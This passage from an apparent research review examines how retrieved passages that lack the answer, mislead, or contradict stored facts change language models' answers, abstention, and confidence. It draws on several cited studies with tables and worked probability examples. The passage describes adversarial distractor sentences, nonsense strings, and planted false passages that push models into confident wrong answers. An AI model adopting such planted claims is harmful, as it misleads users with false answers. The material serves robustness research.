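Models abstained 17.4 points less often when the category was kept than when the sentence was deleted. The question and the options were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the category name itself makes models more likely to answer.

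This result is weaker evidence that the models shouldn't have answered, because most of the extra answers were right. Correct answers rose by 12.3 points and wrong ones by 5.1. This may be partly because the category rules out some of the options. Only 106 questions with named pages had four closely related wrong options, so at least 24 of the 130 questions included a disease that was not closely related to the answer.

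The animal questions have the same problem. In one, the right answer is the fish *Hymenocephalus lethonemus*, and no other option belongs to that genus. If an edited page gave only the genus, a careful reader could still pick the right fish. Across the animal questions, keeping the genus lowered abstention by 27.7 points and raised correct answers by 21.0 points, but raised wrong answers by only 6.7.

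Another result fits the proposed mechanism better. In the main experiment, abstention was 17 to 18 points lower than with silent pages when the category had up to 20 members. For larger categories it was 6.5 points lower, with an interval that included zero. Every question offered five diseases whatever the category's size, so a narrow category seems to make a question look more answerable even when the list of choices is no shorter.

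### How confident the wrong guesses are

Rayeed and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. Across five models, AUROC was 0.59 to 0.72 on family-only pages and 0.73 to 0.87 on named pages. The four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters gave their wrong guesses a mean probability of 0.77 to 0.99. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.99 when it was wrong and 0.98 when it was right, so no confidence threshold would do much to filter out its errors.

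The AUROC comparison with named pages is rough because models made few errors on them, only four for Qwen2.5-7B and three for Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC was also almost the same on both types of page, at 0.73 and 0.72.

Some answers scored as confident errors may be correct. One page says that the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, and the database gives the answer as *Klebsiella* pneumonia. All five models chose another type of pneumonia, with probabilities of up to 1.00. Two of them chose Legionnaires' disease, which moxifloxacin treats, though the database doesn't list it.

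Rayeed and colleagues don't count errors above a fixed probability, but they do report the share of wrong answers and the median probability of those answers across all 856 questions, which is enough to put limits on the count. For OLMo 2 with family-only pages, 42.6% of answers were wrong and their median probability was 0.84, so at least 21.3% of all answers were wrong and had a probability above 0.80. The same reasoning gives the other limits.

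| Model | Confident errors, silent pages | Confident errors, family-only pages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | at most 2.7% | at least 8.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | at most 14.0% | at least 21.3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | at most 11.0% | at least 12.5% |

All three models made more confident errors with family-only pages, though the questions differ between the columns, so the page doesn't explain the whole gap. Silent pages led to fewer wrong answers, but the models were often confident in those too, with median confidence of 0.99 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.76 for OLMo 2 and 0.81 for Granite.

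Telling the models to decline when the page names only a broad category (a family-only page) didn't solve the problem. Abstention rose by 15.2 points with family-only pages, but also by 14.0 points with silent pages and by 9.1 points with named pages, which contained the answer. A larger model didn't help either. Qwen2.5-14B was right 58.4% of the time when it answered from a family-only page, compared with 59.4% for the 7B version.

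### Is partial evidence a kind of its own?

A family-only page counts as a related passage without the answer under the definitions, because it neither states the right disease nor favours a wrong one over it. Yet models respond to it quite differently from a silent page. On the animal questions, one of the two types raised abstention and the other lowered it, and an average over both would hide that.

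Rayeed and colleagues argue for treating partial evidence as a separate case, which they call "resolvable insufficiency", because a system can respond to it differently. If a page has no evidence about the answer, the system needs to search again or abstain. If a page names only the disease's broader category, the system could look that category up in a medical classification and get a short list of candidates. Given the right category, the list had a median of 14 diseases and contained the answer 98.5% of the time. Finding the right category on the page is much harder, because an article about a drug mentions many diseases. The best fully automatic version recovered a true answer for 26.8% of the facts.

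The argument against treating these passages as a separate kind of distractor is that partial evidence comes in degrees. "The Eiffel Tower opened in the 1880s" leaves ten possible years, "in the nineteenth century" leaves a hundred, and even the passage about its height and paint rules out any year before it was built. Rayeed and colleagues draw the line at two levels above the answer in a classification, which works for diseases and species but has no obvious equivalent for dates or people. The line also depends on the answer options, because a passage that gives only the category effectively gives the answer if just one option fits.

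Partial evidence fits better as a subgroup of related passages than as a fifth kind. Experimenters should still record it separately, for instance by noting how far the passage narrows the set of plausible answers, because it is common enough to affect results. Among 3,444 facts about drugs, the reference text named the exact disease for 22.5%, only its category for 13.3% and neither for 64.2%.

### Refusals with ten search results

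Pages that lacked the answer made models refuse questions they could otherwise answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found the same behaviour with ordinary search results. They call their passages "irrelevant", but most should be on the question's topic, and some are probably misleading. They chose the passages with a search that matched both words and meaning, then reranked the results to make them difficult.

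Qwen2.5-7B refused to answer 2.7% of the questions when it was given no passages. It refused 36.3% when it was given ten passages that were on the topic but lacked the answer, and none when one of the ten contained the answer. Zhou and colleagues also sampled the model's answers repeatedly without passages to find out which questions it could answer on its own. With the ten passages that lacked the answer, it refused 35.5% of those questions. The study's other figures imply that it refused about 37% of the questions it couldn't answer on its own, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with what it knew.

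The same figures show where the refusals came from.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 40.0% | 57.3% | 2.7% |
| Ten passages, none with the answer | 10.7% | 53.0% | 36.3% |

Refusals rose by about 34 points while wrong answers fell by only 4, so correct answers fell by about 30. Among the questions the model answered, the share it got wrong rose from 21.7% to 50.0%. With the silent pages, by contrast, wrong answers became much rarer. The difference may arise because a silent page mentions neither the right disease nor its category, while ten search results on one subject are likely to include a few names or dates that the model could mistake for the answer. The studies also differ in format and number of passages, so this is only a plausible explanation.

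Adding unhelpful passages made confidence less reliable by some measures and more reliable by others. Zhou and colleagues excluded refusals and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and constant 50% confidence scores 0.25. For a Llama model on English questions, they sampled 16 answers per question and used the share that agreed with the most common one as the confidence. The Brier score for this measure worsened from 0.127 closed-book to 0.192 with ten unhelpful passages, while the score for verbal confidence from a single prompt improved from 0.445 to 0.139.

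The results were broadly similar in English and Chinese. All eight scores for verbal confidence improved, while five of the six scores based on agreement between samples got worse. Verbal confidence had more room to improve, because some of its closed-book scores were far worse than if the model had always stated 50% confidence. By the agreement measures, the model was consistently confident in the closed-book test on questions it knew well. With the ten passages, its confidence on those questions varied widely, and its accuracy fell so far that it was strongly overconfident overall.

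### When the answer is in the prompt too

A search program often finds an answering passage along with several related ones that lack the answer. The model should then pick out the answering passage rather than abstain. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tested how the share of "hard distractors" in the prompt affects a model's ability to do this. For the distractors, they took Wikipedia passages that a keyword search ranked highly for the question and had GPT-4o mini remove any that contained the answer. They mixed the remaining passages with an answering passage and filled the rest of the prompt with either a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages.

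The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with prompts of 128,000 tokens. The last column gives the share of the total accuracy loss that came with the first tenth of hard distractors. If each distractor did equal harm, this share would be 10%.

| Model | Rest of the prompt | No hard distractors | 10% hard | 100% hard | Loss in first tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
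| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeated sentence | 87.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random passages | 82.5% | 66.0% | 62.5% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeated sentence | 68.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random passages | 44.5% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Repeated sentence | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Random passages | 91.5% | 82.0% | 76.5% | 63% |

Each accuracy figure is based on 200 questions and could be off by about six points, so the last column is approximate. (Gao and colleagues report 58% for Qwen2.5-7B in their text, but it works out to 63% from their accuracy figures.) The rows with random passages are especially useful because prompt length stays the same and only the kind of passage changes. Llama-3.1-8B lost 20 points when hard distractors replaced off-topic passages, and prompt length can't explain that drop.

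The steep early loss isn't universal. With 4,000-token prompts and the repeated sentence, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% with no hard distractors, 89.5% when a tenth of the distractors were hard, and 82.5% when all of them were. Even at 128,000 tokens, only about 22% of Qwen3-Next-80B's loss on PopQA's obscure questions came from making the first tenth of the distractors hard.

Gao and colleagues explain the early loss through attention. The passages in a prompt compete for a fixed total of attention, and a passage that resembles the question takes a larger share. If p is the proportion of distractors that are hard, the attention left for the answering passage is

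A(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the total weight of the distractors, relative to the answering passage, if all of them are easy, and b is their total weight if all of them are hard. The weight of everything else in the prompt is c. Because b is much larger than a, the first few hard distractors increase the denominator sharply. Later ones add the same amount to a total that is already large, so each makes less difference.

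In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that locate relevant text, a hard distractor carried about 340 times as much weight per token as the repeated sentence. When a tenth of the distractors are hard, their weight is 0.1 × 340 = 34, compared with 0.9 for the rest, so they take about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors. If distractors dominate the total, the formula implies that attention on the answering passage also falls by about 97% as the hard share rises from zero to a tenth, but accuracy fell by only a sixth. The formula therefore accounts for the shape of the curve but not the size of the accuracy loss.

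Gao and colleagues tested filtering by starting with prompts of 131,000 tokens and removing either mostly hard distractors or mostly random passages. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount either way until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens, which suggests that most of the gain came from shortening them. Removing mostly hard distractors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when almost no hard distractors were left.

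These results measure only accuracy, so they can't show whether hard distractors cause refusals or confident errors. They also don't isolate the effect of related passages that lack the answer, because the screening removed passages that contained the right answer but not those that appeared to support a wrong one. Gao and colleagues describe the remaining passages as "genuinely misleading". For example, a page about the right tower that gave the wrong year would have passed the screening. Comparing each wrong reply with the passages in its prompt would show how often the model copied its error from one of them.

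## How does a passage mislead without contradicting what the model knows?

A wrong answer is easiest to trace to its source when the experimenters planted that source. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of Wikipedia paragraphs and tested whether programs could still answer questions from them. When the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the four programs they studied most closely took the wrong answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time.

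A misleading passage probably works in three steps. First, it puts a wrong candidate in the prompt, such as 1900 for the opening of the Eiffel Tower. Second, the model adopts that candidate because it is the right type of answer and appears next to words from the question. Third, if asked for its confidence, the model rates that answer while the passage that seems to support it is still in the prompt. The passage contradicts nothing the model has stored, so no conflict lowers its confidence. Wrong answers should therefore usually match the planted candidate and come with high confidence. The evidence is much better for the first two steps than for the third.

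### Sentences about somebody else

The programs in the 2017 study predate today's language models and could answer only by copying text from the paragraph, so they could neither abstain nor answer from memory. In one example, the paragraph describes John Elway winning Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. One program answered Elway until Jia and Liang added a sentence stating that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. It then answered Dean. The added sentence is about another man and another game, so it doesn't contradict the right answer.

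To make such sentences, software replaced names, numbers and adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, chose a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. Sixteen programs were scored by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one. Their average fell from 75.4% to 36.4% with whichever sentence lowered each program's score the most, and to about 47% with a sentence picked at random. People's scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% with a random sentence.

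Retraining one program on these sentences raised its score on them from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained program scored only 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. Strings of ten words that didn't need to make sense, chosen by trial and error, lowered the average score of the four main programs to 6.7%.

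### Hypotheticals, denials and hedges

More recent work has looked at other ways to suggest a wrong answer. For *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of four types of passage and had it write passages of each type. One example question is which city has the Petronas Towers (Kuala Lumpur).

| Type | What the example passage reports | Wrong answer on offer |
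|---|---|---|
| Related topic | A travel agency that sells tickets to the towers has its main offices in Rome | Rome |
| Hypothetical | Planners considered Petaling Jaya as a site for the towers | Petaling Jaya |
| Negation | Petaling Jaya is not home to the towers | Petaling Jaya |
| Modal (hedged) statement | A singer who isn't sure recalls that the towers are in Petaling Jaya | Petaling Jaya |

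None of these passages places the towers outside Kuala Lumpur. Their labels don't exactly match the four kinds of distractor. "Related topic" passages are often misleading, because the instructions require an entity similar to the one in the question. One example answers a question about Abraham Lincoln's birth with his son's birth date. The negation example counts as a related passage without the answer, because it negates the wrong answer it mentions.

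Claude sometimes blurred the types as well. One passage, written as a hedged statement, instead says it is incorrect that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B still named that film, although the prompt also included a passage with the right one. Another passage, written as a negation, denies that Shakespeare, Byron or Chaucer wrote "Roses are red", but also says the verse has French origins and credits Pierre de Ronsard. Llama-3.1-8B copied that claim and answered Ronsard. This would be a conflicting passage for a model that had stored the expected answer, Edmund Spenser.

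A plainly false claim, such as that the Petřín tower has 312 stairs, also misleads a model that has no belief about the matter. The model goes from answering "I don't know" to giving a confident wrong answer. This harm is easy to miss because the model's accuracy on that question is zero with or without the passage.

### A true detail and a wrong sum

In maths problems, a misleading detail can suggest a wrong calculation without stating a wrong answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called GSM-NoOp, which adds clauses to school maths problems that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B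 both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The number 185 does not appear in the problem, so both models must have calculated it. These two very different models made the same mistake, which fits the prediction that errors gather on one wrong answer. But this is only one example, and the study reports accuracy, not how the wrong answers were distributed.

Every model lost accuracy on GSM-NoOp. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65%, and even o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, declined significantly. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models tended to turn any statement into an operation, such as multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. Showing a model eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and no extra clause, often didn't help, though some weaker models improved a lot. The researchers take this as evidence that models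 match patterns from training instead of reasoning. They also suggest that the training problems contained only necessary information, so using every detail would have worked during training.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked for the fault inside Llama-3.3-70B. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems, so Qu and Gomes wrote new ones in the same style. They found that the model works in stages across its 80 layers. It discards the story's names by layer 22, selects the operations by layer 36, fills in the numbers by layer 40 and computes the result by the last layer. They located the choice of operations by copying internal states between pairs of problems that differed by one operation and checking when the answer changed.

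The irrelevant clause disrupts the model's choice of operations. In the kiwi problem, the subtraction would enter the plan before the model does any arithmetic. Qu and Gomes traced the failure to a small set of attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. Some heads pushed towards the wrong plan and others against it, and strengthening the second group fixed about half of the failures. Switching off either group made accuracy collapse on problems the model normally solves, so the model also needs the heads that push towards the wrong plan.

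These results may not apply to current reasoning models. The o1 models are two years old, and Llama-3.3-70B is not a reasoning model.

### A score for distraction

For a passage p and a question q, the distraction score of Amiraz and colleagues is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where "NO-RESPONSE" is the fixed no-answer reply. The prompt also tells the model to ignore its own knowledge. The researchers removed any passage that stated or implied the right answer, so abstaining was always correct. They then read off the probability that the reply would begin with the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", which takes a single pass through the model. If that probability is 5%, the passage scores 0.95.

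Across 4,700 questions from four sets, most passages scored close to 0 or close to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% of the scores were below 0.2 or above 0.8, as were about 90% for the Qwen models. An average score of 0.5 therefore usually reflects a mix of harmless passages and very distracting ones, with few in between.

Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results scored higher for distraction than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second program that many systems use to reorder the best results, made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. This is probably because irrelevant passages reach the top by resembling an answer, and that resemblance also misleads the model. Better search may therefore find the answer more often while making the remaining wrong passages more harmful.

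The researchers also modified the search to favour passages close to the question but far from the answer. The search program represents each text as a list of numbers called an embedding, and they subtracted the answer's embedding from the question's. The passages this search found were less distracting than those from ordinary search. Among the passages Claude wrote, hedged statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. Search with reranking produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting one.

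Related-topic passages score low even though many of them resemble the look-alike sentences that fooled programs in 2017. Newer models may be better at telling one person or place from another. However, the comparison is loose because the 2017 test always included the right answer and never let programs abstain.

A passage's score also predicts how much harm it does when the answer is in the prompt. The next table shows accuracy on Natural Questions when the only passage in the prompt is one that answers the question, and how many percentage points accuracy drops when a distractor that scored below 0.2 or above 0.8 is added.

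| Model | Accuracy, answering passage alone | Points lost, low-scoring distractor | Points lost, high-scoring distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

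High-scoring distractors lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points compared with the answering passage alone. Any second passage makes the prompt longer, so low-scoring distractors are a better baseline, and against them the drop was 5 to 8 points. The true harm may be somewhat larger, because a reply counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, even beside a wrong one.

When no passage contained the answer, models often failed to give answers they seem to have stored. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with highly distracting passages. They then tested it on TriviaQA questions whose passages didn't contain the answer, without asking it to abstain. Its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 68.9%, compared with 56.8% after training on ordinary search results. Training on 800 unrelated questions can't have taught it many trivia answers, so it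 probably already knew the additional answers but had failed to use them before training.

### What the score leaves out

The score measures how likely a model is to answer, not which answer it gives. In this invented example, three passages get the same score on the Eiffel Tower question for different reasons.

| Passage | Abstains | Answers 1889 | Answers 1900 | Answers another year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
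| A | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0% | 0.95 |
| B | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85%, spread over many years | 0.95 |

With passage A, the model adopts one wrong candidate, as the three-step account predicts. With B, it ignores the instruction and gives the right answer from memory, and with C, it guesses. Amiraz and colleagues take the scores near the extremes as a sign that models respond with high confidence even when wrong. But a high score doesn't show that a model is confident in a wrong answer, because the model can be almost certain to answer while being completely unsure which year to give.

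A high score may also mean that a model is bad at following instructions. Falcon-3-3B gave most passages scores near 1 because it often answered despite the instruction to abstain.

The study's individual examples do show copying. One question asks when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, which was in April 2005. A passage found by search correctly says that a later dubbed version began there on September 29, 2007. This passage scored 1.00 with all seven models, and Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even when its prompt included the passage containing the correct answer. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but the same experiment could measure this by recording the replies along with the scores.

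### Consistently wrong, with low uncertainty

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with a correct passage and 15 times with a misleading passage written by another model. With the misleading passage, the share of correct answers was near zero for most questions, so the models were consistently wrong rather than alternating between the right answer and the passage's. This doesn't show that they repeated the same wrong answer, because 15 different errors would also give a share of zero.

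The researchers estimated uncertainty from the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, before it converts them to probabilities. If aₖ is the score of the k-th candidate, the uncertainty at a token is

EU = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1)

where the sum covers the K highest-scoring candidates. High scores therefore mean low uncertainty. They averaged this over the most certain tokens in each reply, and looked at questions that a model got mostly right without a passage and mostly wrong with a misleading one. Uncertainty should have risen on these questions. Instead it generally shifted lower or became more concentrated at low values in all three models, most clearly in Gemma3-12B. In a fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, it stayed about level.

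Most of these questions involve conflicts, despite the word "misleading". The model usually answered correctly without a passage, and the passage supported a different answer. Such a passage would avoid a conflict only if it hinted at the wrong answer without asserting it. The paper's opening example is also a conflict, since Qwen2.5-7B names Joe Biden as US president when it has no passage, and "Oliver Trump" when a passage claims that he won the 2024 election. The low uncertainty is therefore better evidence about false claims that contradict what a model already believes than about misleading passages.

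The prompts also differed, because those with a passage included an instruction to answer only from the sources provided. A model that gave the passage's answer was therefore following instructions, and the instruction alone may have lowered uncertainty. The most certain tokens in a short reply may also be words repeated from the question, which are weak evidence of the model's confidence in its answer.

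Zhou, Medina and Chawla also trained classifiers to detect wrong answers from a model's hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.591 for average token log-probability. They tested the classifiers on questions without planted passages, so the results don't show whether the method would detect an answer copied from a misleading passage.

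### Confidence in the answer already given

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on how a model rates an answer it has adopted. Their prompts contained only a question, the model's answer and a request to rate that answer from 0 to 99, so they did not test distractor passages. When the model was wrong but confident, they replaced its answer in the chat history with another and asked for the rating again.

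The change was measured using the gap between the model's raw scores for high ratings, from 70 to 99, and its raw scores for low ratings, from 0 to 30. A larger gap means a stronger preference for high ratings. The table shows how much the gap shrank for Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA. The examples come from a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model had answered "architect".

| Replacement answer | Example | Average change in the gap |
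|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

The right answer lowered the model's confidence about as much as an absurd one did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said rather than in what is true. They had selected cases where the right answer sharply lowered confidence, which guarantees a large drop in the first row but not the similar drops in the other rows. Because of this selection, the result may not hold for errors in general.

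The components that raise the model's stated confidence also mostly differ from those that retrieve the answer. For the same model and question set, only 3 of the 10 most important components were the same for both. Adjusting the confidence components made ratings match accuracy better. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the activity of ten components with an average lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.018. But the Brier score afterwards was 0.161, about what a model would get if it always stated 20% confidence and was right 20% of the time. The adjustment may have made the ratings uniformly low without making them better at identifying errors.

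Each replacement answer lowered the model's confidence even though it appeared in the chat as the model's own reply, so the rating seems to depend on whether the model would have produced that answer itself. A model that adopts 1900 from the exhibition passage would produce it, at least while the passage is in the prompt, so it should rate 1900 highly. If this explanation is right, deleting the passage and asking about 1900 again should lower the rating.

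## What happens when a passage contradicts what the model has learned?

When a passage contradicts a model's closed-book answer, the model has evidence for two different answers. Which one it should give depends on its confidence in the closed-book answer and how reliable the passage's source is.

### What a calibrated model should do

Suppose a model gives 1889 a probability of 0.80 as the Eiffel Tower's opening year, 1891 a probability of 0.05, and all other years 0.15 between them. A source then states that the tower opened in 1891. Suppose too that whenever this source errs, it picks evenly among ten wrong answers. If r is how often the source is right and P(B) is the model's earlier probability for the stated answer, the new probability is

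P(B | source states B) = P(B) × r / [P(B) × r + (1 − P(B)) × (1 − r)/10]

For a source that is right 90% of the time, this is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0095), or about 0.83.

| Answer | Before the passage | Source right 90% of the time | Source right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1891 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Other years | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The model should switch to 1891 in the first case and keep 1889 in the second, though with much less confidence than before. Switching is the better choice once the source's reliability passes about 62%, so neither following a passage nor resisting it is an error in itself. Even a perfectly calibrated model that follows the passage with 83% confidence will be wrong 17% of the time. With an 80% threshold, those answers count as confident errors, so one such error is weak evidence about calibration.

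The result depends heavily on the model's initial probabilities. If the model had given 1889 a probability of 0.99 and 1891 only 0.001, the source would have to be right about 99% of the time for 1891 to become the more likely answer. The result also depends on which wrong answers the source gives. Suppose 1891 were a popular misconception, and the source gave that year every time it was wrong. With the original probabilities, a source that was right 90% of the time would then raise 1891 only to 0.32, leaving 1889 ahead at 0.57.

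Most experiments on conflict give the model a passage without indicating how reliable the passage is. Without that information, researchers have no correct rate of context-following to compare the results with, which is one reason they have described similar behaviour as both stubborn and gullible.

### Why the early studies disagreed

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answer a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another of the same type. In one example, the altered passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers that the country fought Germany. The researchers mainly tested versions of T5, an older language model, which they trained further on question sets.

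The model trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the one trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, kept it up to 75% of the time. The Natural Questions model rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and the NewsQA model gave it much less often. Many replies matched neither answer, and these were usually wrong. Models kept the original answer most often on questions from their own training set, and larger T5 models kept it more often than smaller ones.

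*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, by Xie and colleagues, reached nearly the opposite conclusion two years later. They collected closed-book answers from eight models, chose a different answer of the same type for each one, and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting it. One passage names the Mauritanian town of Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a government website. When a passage like this was the only one in the prompt, the models usually accepted it. Jeripity Venkata later reported that models followed such passages about 96% of the time.

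The two studies differ in many ways, but Xie and colleagues also tried word substitution on the same models they tested with fluent passages written from scratch. With substitution, the models mostly kept their stored answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. Given a sentence that names London as the capital of the USA and mentions the Washington Monument, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. Since the models were the same, the way the passage was written must explain much of the difference. Unlike a fluent passage written from scratch, a substituted passage keeps details that fit the old answer.

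Grammar probably explains little of this. Human graders rated 84% of the main type of substituted passages in the 2021 study as fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. Other differences may matter more. Longpre and colleagues trained their models on many of the test questions, and selected cases by whether a model had answered correctly from the original passage, not by a closed-book test. Some of their passages may therefore not have contradicted a stored answer. Xie and colleagues removed questions on which a model's stored answer seemed unstable. They also offered only three choices (the stored answer, the passage's answer and "Uncertain"), so models could not give some other answer, as they often did in the 2021 study.

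A more recent test supports the explanation based on coherence. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller compared a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. The coherent passage raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. But for one Pythia model, placing an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question also raised the share of false answers, from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered that share, by up to 39 percentage points. So for some models, part of the apparent effect of coherence may come from the extra text.

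The wording of the question mattered even more. Replacing "Q: What is the capital of Poland?" with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of answers that came from what the model had learned by up to 95 percentage points in one model, Qwen3-14B. A single prompt is therefore a poor measure of how often a model follows the passage.

Both early studies also relied mostly on invented passages. Kortukov and colleagues instead used real documents that correct a model's wrong closed-book answer. Across six question sets, the models repeated their old wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Llama2-7B did so in 1.6% of cases on average, while 77.0% of its replies were correct and 21.3% gave a new wrong answer, so misreading the document was a far more common problem than ignoring it.

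Models were more likely to keep their stored answer when it also appeared somewhere in the document. This may help explain why the models Xie and colleagues tested tended to keep their stored answer when given one passage supporting it and one against it.

### A lone passage, a prior answer and an instruction

Jeripity Venkata argues that much of the disagreement comes from mixing three situations. When the passage appears alone, the quality of its text matters most. When the conversation also includes the model's own answer, the main factor is how well the model has learned the fact. When the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction has the most influence.

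The next table shows how often five models gave the false passage's answer in his test of 450 questions. "After answering" means the chat history already contained the model's closed-book answer. The two columns after it split those results by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For the last column, he told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

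| Model | Lone passage | After answering, all facts | After answering, obscure third | After answering, famous third | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 41% |

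The last column covers all replies to 100 of the questions. The preprint's summary figures are higher, from 6.1% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for DeepSeek, apparently because they exclude replies that matched neither answer.

When the passage stood alone, how famous a fact was made almost no difference to four of the models. Claude gave the false answer for 98.7% of the famous facts. A calibrated model would give the false answer much less often for facts it knows well, unless it took the passage as something the user wanted it to assume. That explanation is plausible because the prompt didn't indicate which source to prefer. It would also explain why a simple instruction reduced the rate of false answers to 5% or 6% for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

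Once they had given an answer, all five models were less likely to follow the passage when its subject was more famous, though the effect was weak for Gemini. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the subject's page views cut the odds of following the passage by 31% to 40%. How often editors had revised the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, did not improve the prediction. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies matched neither the passage's answer nor its own, so its low rate of following the passage doesn't mean that it kept its own answer in all the remaining cases.

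Plausibility may partly explain the popularity effect. The software picked false answers at random from the right category, which sometimes produced absurd claims, such as that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Such claims are easier to spot when the subject is famous. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone passage, the link between fame and following in the later test fell by about half, from 0.34 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but remained statistically significant.

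Popularity also doesn't reliably predict whether some models will keep their stored answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models kept the stored capital more often for frequently mentioned countries in 17 of the 31 cases. They found no relation in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, possibly because a model trained on enough text stores even rare facts firmly.

The preprint has a single author and some careless errors. Its reference list gives a paper by Augenstein the identifier of *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. It then claims that its theory resolves four contradictions, including one between "Augenstein" and Xie, but both of those conflicting findings come from Xie and colleagues. The discussion also gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 follows false passages about famous facts after answering, but that is the rate for obscure facts.

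### What the task asks for

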